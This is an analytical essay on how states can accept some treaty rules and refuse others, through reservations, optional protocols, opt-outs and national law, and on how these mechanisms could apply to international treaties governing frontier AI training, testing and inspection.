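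## How states can accept some rules and refuse others

Withdrawal is a drastic step for a government that objects to a single rule. Under Article 44 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a state can withdraw only from a whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the other parties agree. Many governments would prefer partial adoption, which means accepting some rules of an agreement or body and refusing others. The legal forms of partial adoption differ in when a state must refuse a rule and how much it can exclude. A state may refuse when it joins, when the body later adopts a new rule, or, less openly, when its legislature turns the rule into national law.

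### Reservations

Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can join part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other parties agree. Where a treaty offers a choice of provisions, the state must make clear which ones it accepts. *Article 17*, a chapter in Dörr and Schmalenbach's 2012 commentary on the convention, calls the provision "scarcely relevant in practice". The reason is probably that drafters who want to offer states a choice write it into the treaty.

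A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for itself. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows any reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The International Court of Justice developed this last test in its 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention. In a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs, a reservation about the language of a state's reports would pass the test, but one that exempted every military run would almost certainly fail.

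When the United States accepted the International Health Regulations in 2006, it reserved the right to carry them out in line with its federal system, which leaves much of public health to the states. It might well attach a similar reservation to an AI treaty, since California and New York have passed AI laws.

The Vienna Convention leaves it mostly to the other parties to react. Suppose country A joins an AI treaty but reserves the right not to report its training runs. Country B says nothing for 12 months, which counts as acceptance. Country C objects but lets the rest of the treaty apply between itself and A. Country D objects and declares that it will have no treaty relations with A at all. Articles 20 and 21 then produce these results:

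- A and B don't have to report to each other, because a reservation works in both directions.
- The reporting rule doesn't apply between A and C either, to the extent of the reservation, so C's objection has changed almost nothing.
- The treaty is not in force between A and D.
- B, C and D still owe one another reports.

B's objection therefore has little effect on A unless B is willing to give up the whole treaty with A. The scheme also assumes that each state owes its duties to other states individually. It works poorly when every state reports to a central body, because B can't easily withhold its reports from A alone.

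Two exceptions in Article 20 would probably matter more for AI. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each joined on the condition that all of them apply it in full, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. If the treaty founds an international organisation, a reservation needs acceptance by the organisation's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Reservations are less common than their prominence in textbooks suggests. The political scientist John King Gamble reported in 1980 that about 85% of the more than a thousand multilateral treaties he examined from 1919 to 1971 had none. Human rights treaties have many more. By November 1994, 46 of the 127 parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had made a total of 150 reservations, according to the UN committee that monitors it. These counts are fairly reliable because states must put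 reservations in writing and send them to the other parties.

Drafters can also forbid reservations. The Montreal Protocol forbids all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles. Its annexes, which contain much of the technical detail, are open to reservations compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

### Menus and optional protocols

Some treaties let each state choose which rules to accept, but set a minimum number. The International Labour Organization's Convention 102 of 1952 sets standards for nine branches of social security. A state has to accept at least three, including at least one of unemployment, old-age, employment injury, invalidity or survivors' benefit. A government can't join by promising only maternity, family and sickness benefits. More than 60 states have joined, including some that could not have afforded all nine branches.

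The revised European Social Charter of 1996 has a higher minimum. Nine of its 31 articles form a core, which includes the right to work and the right to bargain collectively. A state must accept at least six of the nine, and at least 16 articles or 63 numbered paragraphs in total. It can add provisions later, and it can drop some as long as it still meets the minimum. France accepted all 98 paragraphs.

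An AI treaty on this pattern might make incident reporting compulsory for everyone and require each state to choose two of three further duties: licensing large training runs, securing trained models against theft, and admitting outside testers. Any two members would then share incident reporting and at least one other duty. But a country that hosted frontier developers could refuse outside testers by choosing licensing and security.

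Optional protocols put the more demanding rules in a separate agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking only the material Iraq had declared. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more of their nuclear industry and gives inspectors wider access, often at 24 hours' notice. States that already had inspection agreements could choose whether to sign. More than 140 have brought the protocol into force. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, had not signed by 2025.

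The protocol can also vary from one state to another. The American version excludes activities of direct significance to national security. The other parties knew about this exclusion because it is in the text, but some exceptions in American law do not appear there.

Protocols let willing states start without waiting for the rest. Even if a treaty says nothing about protocols, Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets a group of parties change it among themselves. The treaty must not prohibit this, and the changes must not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Twenty members of an AI treaty could admit one another's testers without the consent of the United States or China, but they would still have no right to send testers to those two countries, where most frontier training takes place.

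### Notified differences in aviation

Once a state has joined, it can no longer make reservations to the original text, unless the treaty or the other parties allow it. Whether it can refuse later rules depends on how the body adopts them.

Aviation is the most permissive case. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention allows a state to depart from an international standard if it finds the standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that won't adjust its rules has 60 days from adoption to say so. ICAO then informs the other members. American air traffic controllers, for example, give pilots the air pressure in inches of mercury instead of the standard hectopascals. The United States publishes dozens of pages of its differences for pilots and airlines.

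However, a state can't notify a difference from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where the rules in force are those established under the convention (Article 12). No country controls that airspace, and two pilots following different national rules could collide. A training run always takes place on some country's territory, so an AI treaty has no obvious counterpart to the high seas. The nearest might be a testing centre run by the certifying body itself, where national differences would serve no purpose.

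The state where an aircraft is registered can set its own airworthiness rules, but other states don't have to accept the result. If the aircraft falls short of an international standard, Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention require a note on its certificate, and it can then fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters. An AI body could similarly record on a model's certificate which tests it did not pass, leaving each country to decide whether to admit the model to its market.

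Notification is the weak point. ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999, and its auditors have repeatedly found that many states lack a working procedure for identifying and reporting differences. The audits measure how well states have implemented the elements of safety oversight, and the worldwide average score has been roughly two thirds in recent years. The score doesn't directly measure unreported differences, but an authority with too few inspectors is unlikely to have compared its rules with 19 technical annexes. ICAO now asks states to complete checklists standard by standard, so that it no longer has to assume that a state complies when it reports nothing. An AI body would need such a checklist from the beginning, because a government that had never examined its developers' practices would not know what differences to report.

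### The health regulations and the American rejection of 2025

An opt-out is a state's right to refuse a rule adopted after it joined. The best-known example is in WHO's *Constitution*, which 61 states signed in July 1946. Under Article 22, as restated in a European Union decision, regulations that the organisation's assembly adopts enter into force for every member except those that notify the director-general of a rejection or reservation in time. The International Health Regulations, which require governments to report outbreaks that might spread abroad, use this procedure. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) reports 196 parties, including all 194 states that were then WHO members.

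In June 2024 the members adopted a set of amendments by consensus. The director-general notified governments on 19 September, and Britain then had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject, or enter reservations to, any or all of them, according to a written statement to the UK Parliament. Britain accepted them all.

The United States rejected all the amendments on 18 July, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) objected that the amendments expanded the WHO's role in emergencies, compelled countries to adopt digital health documents and did too little about Chinese influence over the organisation. They also pointed out that the amendments would otherwise have become binding on the United States even though it was leaving the WHO.

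Some of the government's other reasons were wrong. HHS and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that the amended regulations would let the WHO order lockdowns. The American fact-check *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) quotes experts who called this "entirely untrue". The rejection was still valid, because a state doesn't have to justify an opt-out. A government under pressure from a developer could reject a testing rule on equally poor grounds.

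The rejection affected only the new text, and the earlier version of the regulations continued to apply to the United States. HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio* (2026) records that the country left the WHO on 22 January 2026. The earlier version may still apply, because a state can be a party to the regulations without being a WHO member.

States have used this right sparingly. Under the director-general's notice of the earlier 2022 amendments, published by the Government of Canada, states had 18 months to refuse, and a later refusal would have no effect. Only Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia refused, about 2% of the parties. The amendments shortened the period for refusing future changes from 18 months to 10, but these four countries kept the longer period because a state can opt out even of changes to the opt-out procedure.

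The low number of refusals may be due as much to how little the rules demand as to loyalty to the system. Many of the duties in the WHO's regulations concern reporting and preparation, and its recommendations during an emergency are not binding. A limit on AI training would take something valuable away from the few states with frontier developers, so those states would be much more likely to refuse it.

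### Objections to whaling limits

The 1946 whaling convention has a similar procedure, with an extra step that lets governments respond to one another. The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits with three quarters of the votes cast, and a change takes effect after 90 days unless a government objects. If one does, the change is suspended for everyone for another 90 days to give others time to object. It then binds every member that has not objected. The extra time is sensible because a government may be willing to stop hunting only if its competitors stop too.

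In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened to restrict Japanese fishing in American waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It has killed several hundred whales in a typical year since then, without breaching the convention, because its objection exempts it from the moratorium.

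Japan's retreat shows that a legal right to refuse does not protect a state from pressure, at least when the pressure comes from a more powerful state. Under an AI treaty, the United States would be the country best able to apply such pressure and the most likely to want to object itself.

Iceland got round the deadline for objecting to the whaling moratorium. It had not objected in 1982, so the moratorium bound it, but it left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Because the whaling convention is the commission's founding treaty, the members had to decide whether to accept the reservation, and they accepted it by a margin of one vote. Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this by barring a returning state from making reservations to rules that bound it when it left.

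### Refusal through national law

A state can also accept a rule internationally but refuse it at home. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions. In one, the Senate asserted its right to make reservations despite the convention's ban on them. Another required the president to certify that no chemical sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad, although the convention provides for analysis at laboratories that its implementing body designates.

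The 1998 statute went further by letting the president refuse routine inspections, as well as challenge inspections, on national security grounds. This exception resembles a reservation in effect, but the other parties never had a chance to accept or reject it.

The exception doesn't reduce the United States' obligations under international law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify a failure to perform a treaty, so a president who refused a lawful inspection would put the country in breach. A valid reservation would have made the same refusal lawful. Other governments can respond to a breach, for example by suspending some of their own obligations if the breach is serious enough, but they have no legal grounds to complain about a state that uses a right the treaty gives it.

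Banning reservations doesn't guarantee that every party accepts every rule, because legislators can still write exceptions into the laws that implement the treaty. A ban may even encourage them to do so, since foreign governments have less influence over those laws. An AI treaty could require states to submit their implementing laws to the certifying body before the treaty takes effect for them, so that the other parties can see any exceptions and dispute them before inspections begin.

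### What the AI drafts allow

The published AI treaties barely address partial adoption. In the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the articles on training, governance, inspections, revision and withdrawal contain no clause on reservations, so the Vienna Convention's general rules would apply. Under those rules, a reservation to an organisation's founding treaty needs the acceptance of the organisation's competent organ. The draft probably counts as such a treaty because it creates a council and a technical staff, and the competent organ would presumably be the council. A third country could then make a reservation only if the United States and China both agreed.

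The same draft gives states no right to opt out of later rules. Only the two founders can avoid a new rule, and only by using their council votes to block it for every state.

A state could still obstruct a rule in particular cases. For example, both the country that requests a challenge inspection and the country being inspected must approve the inspection team. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid delay, but the inspected country would still have some control over who came.

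MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no opt-out for amendments either, but it gives every party a veto. A third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under that rule, the American rejection in 2025 would have stopped the health amendments for all 196 parties, instead of only for the United States.

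Requiring unanimity for amendments serves the draft's aim of making limits hard to loosen, but it also makes them hard to extend by amendment. A government that only wanted to stay out of a new rule would have to block it for everyone. The council can change technical definitions and methods by majority vote, and these changes also bind states that voted against them.

MIRI expects different parts of the draft to end up in different treaties. Nuclear weapons were handled this way, with separate agreements that created the IAEA, limited the spread of weapons and reduced American and Soviet arsenals. Splitting the draft would bring back partial adoption, since a state could join the treaty that controls chips and stay out of the one that restricts research. The draft also notes that each country negotiated the details of its nuclear inspections with the IAEA, which leaves room for differences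 even between states under the same treaty.

Under this draft, a state that stayed out completely could not own, without supervision, AI chips or chip-making equipment that might lead to superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Both drafts propose the solution already used for nuclear material, where Taiwan accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the NPT.

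*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier and shorter draft, leaves states the most freedom. It proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring safeguards for those above 10²¹. The treaty has no clause on reservations or amendments and needs only two ratifications to enter into force. States would meet at least once a year to review the limit, but the power to adjust it would belong to an agency whose creation they promise only to negotiate. Until the agency exists, a change would presumably need an ordinary amendment, which under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention binds only the states that accept it. Any party could therefore keep the old limit while others adopted a stricter one.

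Under Miotti's draft, each state recognises the need for a protocol on independent evaluators and undertakes to negotiate it in good faith. A state that did so could still decline to sign the protocol without breaking its promise. The draft also allows any state to adopt stricter rules of its own.

### One testing rule under each form

Suppose a developer must pause any training run at 10²⁶ FLOP until testers from outside the company have evaluated the checkpoint. The international body approves the testers, who may come from any member state. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally ban a run of this size. It allows monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which don't have to stop partway for a test unless the technical staff order a pause.

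A company plans a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would reach the stopping point after 29 days and need another 87 to finish. A two-week evaluation would lengthen the run by about 12%. If the chips stood idle and cost $2 an hour each, the pause would cost $67 million, although the company could use them for other work in the meantime. The company's government is worried less about the delay than about foreign testers learning how the model works, and wants its own AI safety institute to do the testing. What it would owe depends on how it refused:

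| Form of refusal | What the government does | What it owes under the testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | States on joining that its own institute will replace the outside testers | It must stop the run at 10²⁶ FLOP until its institute has evaluated the checkpoint |
| Menu | Leaves testing out of the provisions it selects | Nothing, but it must carry out the provisions it selected |
| Optional protocol | Joins the main treaty and not the testing protocol | Nothing beyond the duties in the main treaty |
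| Notified difference | Tells the body within 60 days that its institute does the testing | A prompt and accurate notice of its own practice |
| Opt-out | Rejects the rule before the deadline | Nothing, but earlier rules still apply |
| Objection | Objects within 90 days, which gives other states more time to object | Nothing while the objection stands |
| National law | Accepts the rule and passes a statute that lets it refuse testers | Everything, so turning the testers away is a breach |

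The reservation comes closest to what this government wants and preserves most of the rule. However, it must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and other members might argue that testers who answer to the developer's own government are not independent enough. The government can also use a reservation only if the rule was in the treaty when the state joined. For a rule that the body adopted later, it would need an opt-out clause or a procedure like aviation's.

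An opt-out usually exempts a state from more than it needs. For example, a government may object only to foreign testers, but if it rejects the whole rule, it also frees the company from having to stop training for tests. The WHO's procedure avoids this by letting a state make a reservation to an amendment instead of rejecting it. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy that procedure and require a state that refuses foreign testers to name the tests it will run instead.

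The notified difference gives other countries the most useful information, provided the notice is accurate. A government that considered the institute's tests as good as its own could accept the model, and another could demand further tests before allowing the model on its market. With an optional protocol or a menu, other countries would know only that the state had no obligation to them to test.

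If the government relied on its national law, the company could lawfully continue the run in that country even though the state was in breach of its obligations under international law. The rest of the run would take 87 days, so a complaint could affect the model only if it were decided within that time.

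## Which AI rules can be adopted separately

A government that turns away foreign testers does little harm to an agreement on reporting accidents, but if it refuses a limit on the size of training runs, the states that accept the limit may be giving up frontier AI without any benefit. Drafters therefore have to decide, for each rule, whether a state can reject it and still join the treaty.

People who favour partial adoption claim that more states will join if they can refuse some rules, that the rules they accept will keep their value without the ones they refuse, and that they will eventually withdraw their refusals. For AI, the second claim matters most, because it is true of some rules and clearly false of others.

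### Whether more states join

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares a right to adjust or leave a treaty to an insurance policy. A state that can limit its losses if the treaty turns out badly is more willing to join and may accept deeper commitments. The argument suits AI because no government knows what models will be able to do in three years. But Helfer warns that if the right is easy to use, states will use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners, fearing this, will invest less in carrying out the treaty.

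A treaty can attract members without letting them refuse individual rules. Nearly every state has joined the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, although both ban reservations. Both treaties restrict trade with non-members, which probably did more to attract members than allowing reservations would have.

The number of members in a treaty is also a poor measure of how much they have committed to. *Avoiding Obligation*, a study of human rights treaties, argues that governments use reservations to avoid obligations that would have real consequences. It looks at the limits already in domestic law and at how likely domestic courts are to enforce the treaty. An AI treaty would probably follow the same pattern, and most of its members could accept a limit on training without having to restrict anyone, because they have no frontier developers.

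Existing AI agreements have won wide support by requiring little of the countries that join them. In 2021 all 193 countries then in UNESCO, including China and Russia, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, as Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick point out in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later the United States and China were among more than eighty states and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Since neither declaration was binding, the change in the American position is weak evidence of how the United States would treat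 a legal duty.

### Wide membership and demanding rules

Drafters who let states refuse rules in a treaty so that more states will join must think that wide membership and demanding rules are hard to combine, but political scientists disagree about whether they are.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting. In their model of two countries that cut tariffs, a 5% cut is stable if each side answers a violation with two periods of high tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. One response is to set deeper rules and admit only states that will rarely need to break them. Downs and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether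 states have to choose between depth and a large membership.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that an organisation can start with a few committed states and admit others in sequence, which greatly eases the conflict between broad membership and deep cooperation. Their evidence comes from the history of the European Union and from twenty environmental agreements.

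Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the conflict between broad membership and strict rules to an assumption that every member must follow the same policy. Suppose eleven states border a lake, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would allow the most, and the members choose a common limit by majority vote. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preferred limit wins. If only the first five join, the third state's limit wins, which is stricter. But many treaties don't work this way. The Kyoto Protocol gave its members different emission limits, and the Montreal Protocol began with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82% of the world's CFCs. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over a separate limit for each member, so the conflict disappears and leaving a state out only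 loses its contribution.

In a 1994 model of environmental treaties that no outside authority enforces, the economist Scott Barrett found that a treaty could keep many members only when cooperation gained them little more than acting alone. When the gains were large, states were strongly tempted to let others make the effort.

An agreement can also weaken as its membership grows, even after a good start. Bearce and Eldredge conclude in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, using data on trade between pairs of countries, that the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, each became less effective at promoting trade as they gained members. The working-paper version links this risk to both bodies' practice of deciding by consensus. An AI body that let every new member block changes could also become less effective as it grew.

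Gilligan's result is a reason to let states adopt a rule to different degrees before letting them refuse it outright. For example, poorer countries could have longer to meet a security standard. The result doesn't help with a limit on training, because his model treats each state's pollution as a separate harm, so a cut by any state is worth having. If a treaty capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP in most countries and 10²⁷ in one, that country would be free to build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

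### Three kinds of rule

Whether an accepted rule keeps its value depends on how states' efforts combine. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) draws a similar distinction between cutting greenhouse gases, which depends on the total effort of all countries, and eradicating smallpox, which a single country that harbours the disease can undo everywhere.

**Additive rules** bring more benefit with each state that adopts them, even if others refuse. Incident reporting is the clearest example. If five states have equally active developers and four of them report accidents, the others still learn from four fifths of the accidents. The loss is larger if the United States is the one that refuses, but the remaining reports are as useful as before. Companies already report in this piecemeal way. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced a framework under which they publish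 how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Security standards are also mostly additive, since each laboratory that protects its models leaves thieves with one fewer target.

**Weakest-link rules** fail if one capable state refuses to adopt them. A cap on training compute is such a rule when it is meant to keep a dangerous system from existing at all. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is supposed to assure the United States and China that neither they nor anyone else is advancing towards superintelligence, so it needs both countries. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, which is how long Chinese developers would take to catch up at their present pace if American developers stopped. A country without advanced chips could refuse without undermining the cap, unless it offered to host other countries' data centres.

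The cap is fragile even among states that have accepted it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses a race between two states that can join an agreement and later abandon it. The more the agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a state loses by leaving. But if breaking the rules for even a short time could give one side a decisive advantage, an agreement that relied on verification alone would be unstable and dangerous. As a remedy, the paper considers building the rules into the chips so that a state could not suddenly ignore them.

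**Reciprocal rules** work only between states that have both accepted them. Inspection is reciprocal because few governments would admit a rival's inspectors without sending their own in return. Among five states, ten pairs could inspect each other. If one state refuses, six pairs remain, and if two refuse, three remain. The number of pairs falls faster than the number of members, but inspection still works between the remaining pairs. For frontier AI, though, the United States and China are the most important pair, and if either refused, the treaty would be much less useful than the number of remaining pairs would imply.

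Shared evaluation results are reciprocal for a different reason. One country can rely on another's tests only if it knows how the testers worked and believes they would report a failure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries, reserves its top tier for cross-border arrangements for countries that have mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement all in place. It counts taking part in joint evaluations separately, as one of several signs of international participation.

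A looser approach is functional equivalence, in which governments accept each other's rules if they achieve the same result by different means. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) recommends it after an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to authorise the use of AI in decisions, while the South-East Asian association ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov considers the outcomes equivalent because people can examine and contest the decisions under either approach. Functional equivalence may be good enough for transparency, but it is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model can pass either a weak test or a strong one and nobody learns of the difference until someone misuses the model.

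Rules also depend on one another. If a state accepts a training cap but refuses inspectors, the other parties can't check that it is keeping its promise, and they may reasonably treat it as having refused the cap. States should therefore have the right to accept or refuse interdependent rules only as a group.

### Rules that fit badly

Whether a rule is additive or weakest-link can depend on its purpose. If governments want a compute cap only to reduce the number of risky training runs, the cap is additive, because each state that obeys it makes the world a little safer. If they want it to prevent superintelligence, it is a weakest-link rule, because a single state that refuses could defeat it. Governments could sign the same text for different purposes, and would then disagree about how much harm a refusal had done.

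If a company keeps copies of a model in several countries, the model is only as secure as its worst-protected copy, because a thief needs only one. Security standards would therefore have to apply wherever the company stores the model, even in countries that had not accepted them. A ban on publishing the parameters of dangerous models has the same weakness, since lawful publication in one country is enough to defeat it.

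Evaluation results can be additive if testers publish them, since anyone can read a published report without offering one in return. Access to confidential results and methods is reciprocal, because a government is unlikely to give it to a state that shares nothing.

Some restraints may not need agreement. Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that a freeze on AI fails as soon as one party suspects another of defecting, whereas other limits benefit each state whatever its rivals do. His examples are human control over lethal force and direct lines for use in a crisis. Human control fits his description fairly well, since an army whose weapons escalate without orders endangers itself, though a commander who expected the enemy's faster machines to win might abandon human control. The crisis line is a reciprocal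 rule, since it is useless unless the other side answers.

### Five states and ten training runs

Safety rules for individual runs stop being additive if developers can move. In an example with invented numbers, five states each host two frontier runs a year. Under a weak rule that all five accept, each run has a 0.5% risk of causing a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year, or one in twenty years.

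A strict rule would cut the risk to 0.1% per run, but only four states accept it. The fifth follows no rule, and its runs each carry a 1% risk. If no developer moves, with eight runs a year in the four states and two in the fifth, the combined risk is (8 × 0.001) + (2 × 0.01) = 0.028 a year. The strict rule is clearly better, even without the fifth state.

However, developers may prefer the country without rules. Klein and Patrick call this regulatory arbitrage and cite it as a reason to harmonise national laws. Each run that moves adds 0.009 to the expected number of disasters. If four runs move, the total is (4 × 0.001) + (6 × 0.01) = 0.064, which is higher than under the weak rule.

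The outcome changes if the fifth state refuses the strict rule but still accepts the weak one:

| Runs that move to the fifth state | Expected disasters a year if it follows no rule | Expected disasters a year if it follows the weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.034 |

If the fifth state follows no rule, the strict rule loses its advantage once three runs move there. But if the fifth state follows the weak rule, the other four can adopt the strict one without making matters worse, because the total would only return to 0.05 even if all eight of their runs moved.

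These results depend on the invented risk figures. If the fifth state's developers rushed to exploit their freedom and their risk rose above 2.1% per run, the strict rule would do worse than the weak one even if no runs moved. Developers can move runs only to places with enough chips and power, so a small country that refused the rule would attract few at first, whereas the United States could host nearly all of them.

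### Whether refusals end

The Genocide Convention offers some support for the claim that states eventually withdraw their refusals. The Soviet Union joined in 1954 with a reservation that kept disputes under the convention out of the International Court of Justice. It withdrew the reservation in 1989, during Gorbachev's reforms, which is partly why Ukraine could bring a case against Russia under the convention in 2022. The United States made a similar reservation when it joined in 1988 and still has it. In the whaling dispute, Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, while Norway kept its own. In these cases, it took a change in domestic policy or a threat from abroad to end a refusal, so time alone doesn't seem to be enough.

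Drafters can make a state's refusal to accept a rule expire. The Council of Europe's 1999 convention on corruption limits most reservations to three years. A state can renew a reservation, but it lapses if the state does not renew it after a reminder, and a monitoring body can ask why the state is keeping it. An AI treaty might use two years, since a government's technical objection to a test could be out of date by then.

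This kind of default may have more effect than its limited legal force suggests. Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) finds that the way a treaty frames a choice strongly affects what states accept, which would not be expected if governments were purely rational. A determined state could still renew its refusal indefinitely, but it would have to defend the refusal in public every two years. That would be a small burden for the United States or China and a larger one for a country that wants a reputation for responsible AI.

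### A closed core and optional annexes

The numerical example supports a treaty with a core that every member must accept in full and annexes that each may refuse. The core would forbid reservations and could include incident reporting, advance notice of large runs and a minimum security standard. The annexes would cover stricter licensing and mutual inspection. Labour and social treaties set a similar minimum, but under this treaty no state could avoid the core by choosing other provisions.

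The most reluctant country the treaty needs would in effect decide how demanding the core rules are. At present that is probably the United States, whose government rejects mandatory licensing but has proposed a channel for incident alerts to China. A core that began with incident reports would be limited, but it would be additive, so nobody would be worse off for starting there.

A training cap needs its own agreement, because any state could refuse it if it were in an annex, and putting it in the core would keep the United States and China out of everything else. The agreement should enter into force only once enough of the right states have joined. Helfer lists two versions of this condition, a minimum number of states and the membership of particular ones. Other treaties require members to account for a certain share of the regulated activity. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed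 eleven ratifications from states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals. Such a condition protects the first states to join, because they are not bound until their rivals have joined too.

A ratification threshold also gives power to the last country needed to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, only Russia could bring the total up to the threshold. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

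A minimum share of world compute would be an awkward condition for bringing an AI treaty into force. Kahl estimates that American companies have 70% of the world's compute and Chinese companies 10%. On those figures, an 80% condition could not be met without the United States, but it could be met without China if countries with half of the remaining compute joined the United States. Only a condition above 90% would require China, and then any other group with a tenth of the world's compute could also keep the treaty from taking effect. Naming both countries would be simpler, but the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is still not in force, shows the risk of naming many more.

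The agreement could apply the same condition after it enters into force, so that the cap lapses if either country leaves. Each country would then know that it would not remain bound if the other left and resumed training. The drawback is that either country could end the cap for everyone, though the cap would have failed anyway if one of them resumed frontier training.

### What a state loses by refusing

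Members can also discourage states from refusing the rules by reserving some benefits for those that accept them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that join, and to set up joint laboratories. These benefits would appeal mainly to countries behind the frontier. States that refuse could also lose access to markets, as in the plan to certify states.

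The method worked for oil tankers. Downs and colleagues recount that from 1954 to 1978 governments tried with little success to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and let ports turn away or detain ships without a certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

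Gilligan distinguishes benefits that members can deny to outsiders, such as low tariffs, from those that reach everybody, such as a thicker ozone layer. An AI body could deny outsiders its test methods, confidential results and shared computing power, but they would still benefit from fewer accidents. It could also withhold incident warnings, but this would be unwise because a developer that never heard of a dangerous fault might repeat it and harm the members too.

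Offers of access to AI are least likely to persuade the countries that have the most of it to share. Klein and Patrick observe that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty could attach strict conditions to civilian nuclear technology because the United States and the Soviet Union both restricted supply, and buyers had no other source. If Western governments set strict conditions for access to AI today, other countries could turn to China. Such access might persuade Kenya or Brazil to accept an annex, but would do little to persuade the United States.

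### Several institutions at once

If states can accept some rules separately, different organisations can manage them. Klein and Patrick expect AI to have a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge, like those that deal with climate change. They give three reasons to prefer this to one central body. First, AI governance has to make progress in several areas at once, and one organisation is unlikely to be good at all of them. Second, separate bodies can have different members, so when a task needs only a few capable states, they do not have to wait for the rest. Third, governments can begin with non-binding arrangements while treaties are impossible, and turn some of those arrangements into law later.

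States already belong to some AI governance bodies and not others. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes forums with wide membership alongside groups that admit only certain states. Even a regional group can be incomplete. The Latin American one includes 17 governments, but not Argentina or Costa Rica, which both attended its first summit. Turbov thinks having many institutions is a strength, because when political friction blocks one, others remain open.

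Klein and Patrick also describe the arrangement's drawbacks. No one is responsible for noticing when every institution has left a task to another. Dissatisfied states can also turn to a friendlier forum or found a rival. Klein and Patrick suggest treating UN standards as a minimum while a smaller group of democracies adopts higher ones and later invites others to join, as the G7 did with money laundering. But other coalitions could copy the method. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which emerged after Klein and Patrick wrote in 2024, might become such a rival if it began to issue certificates.

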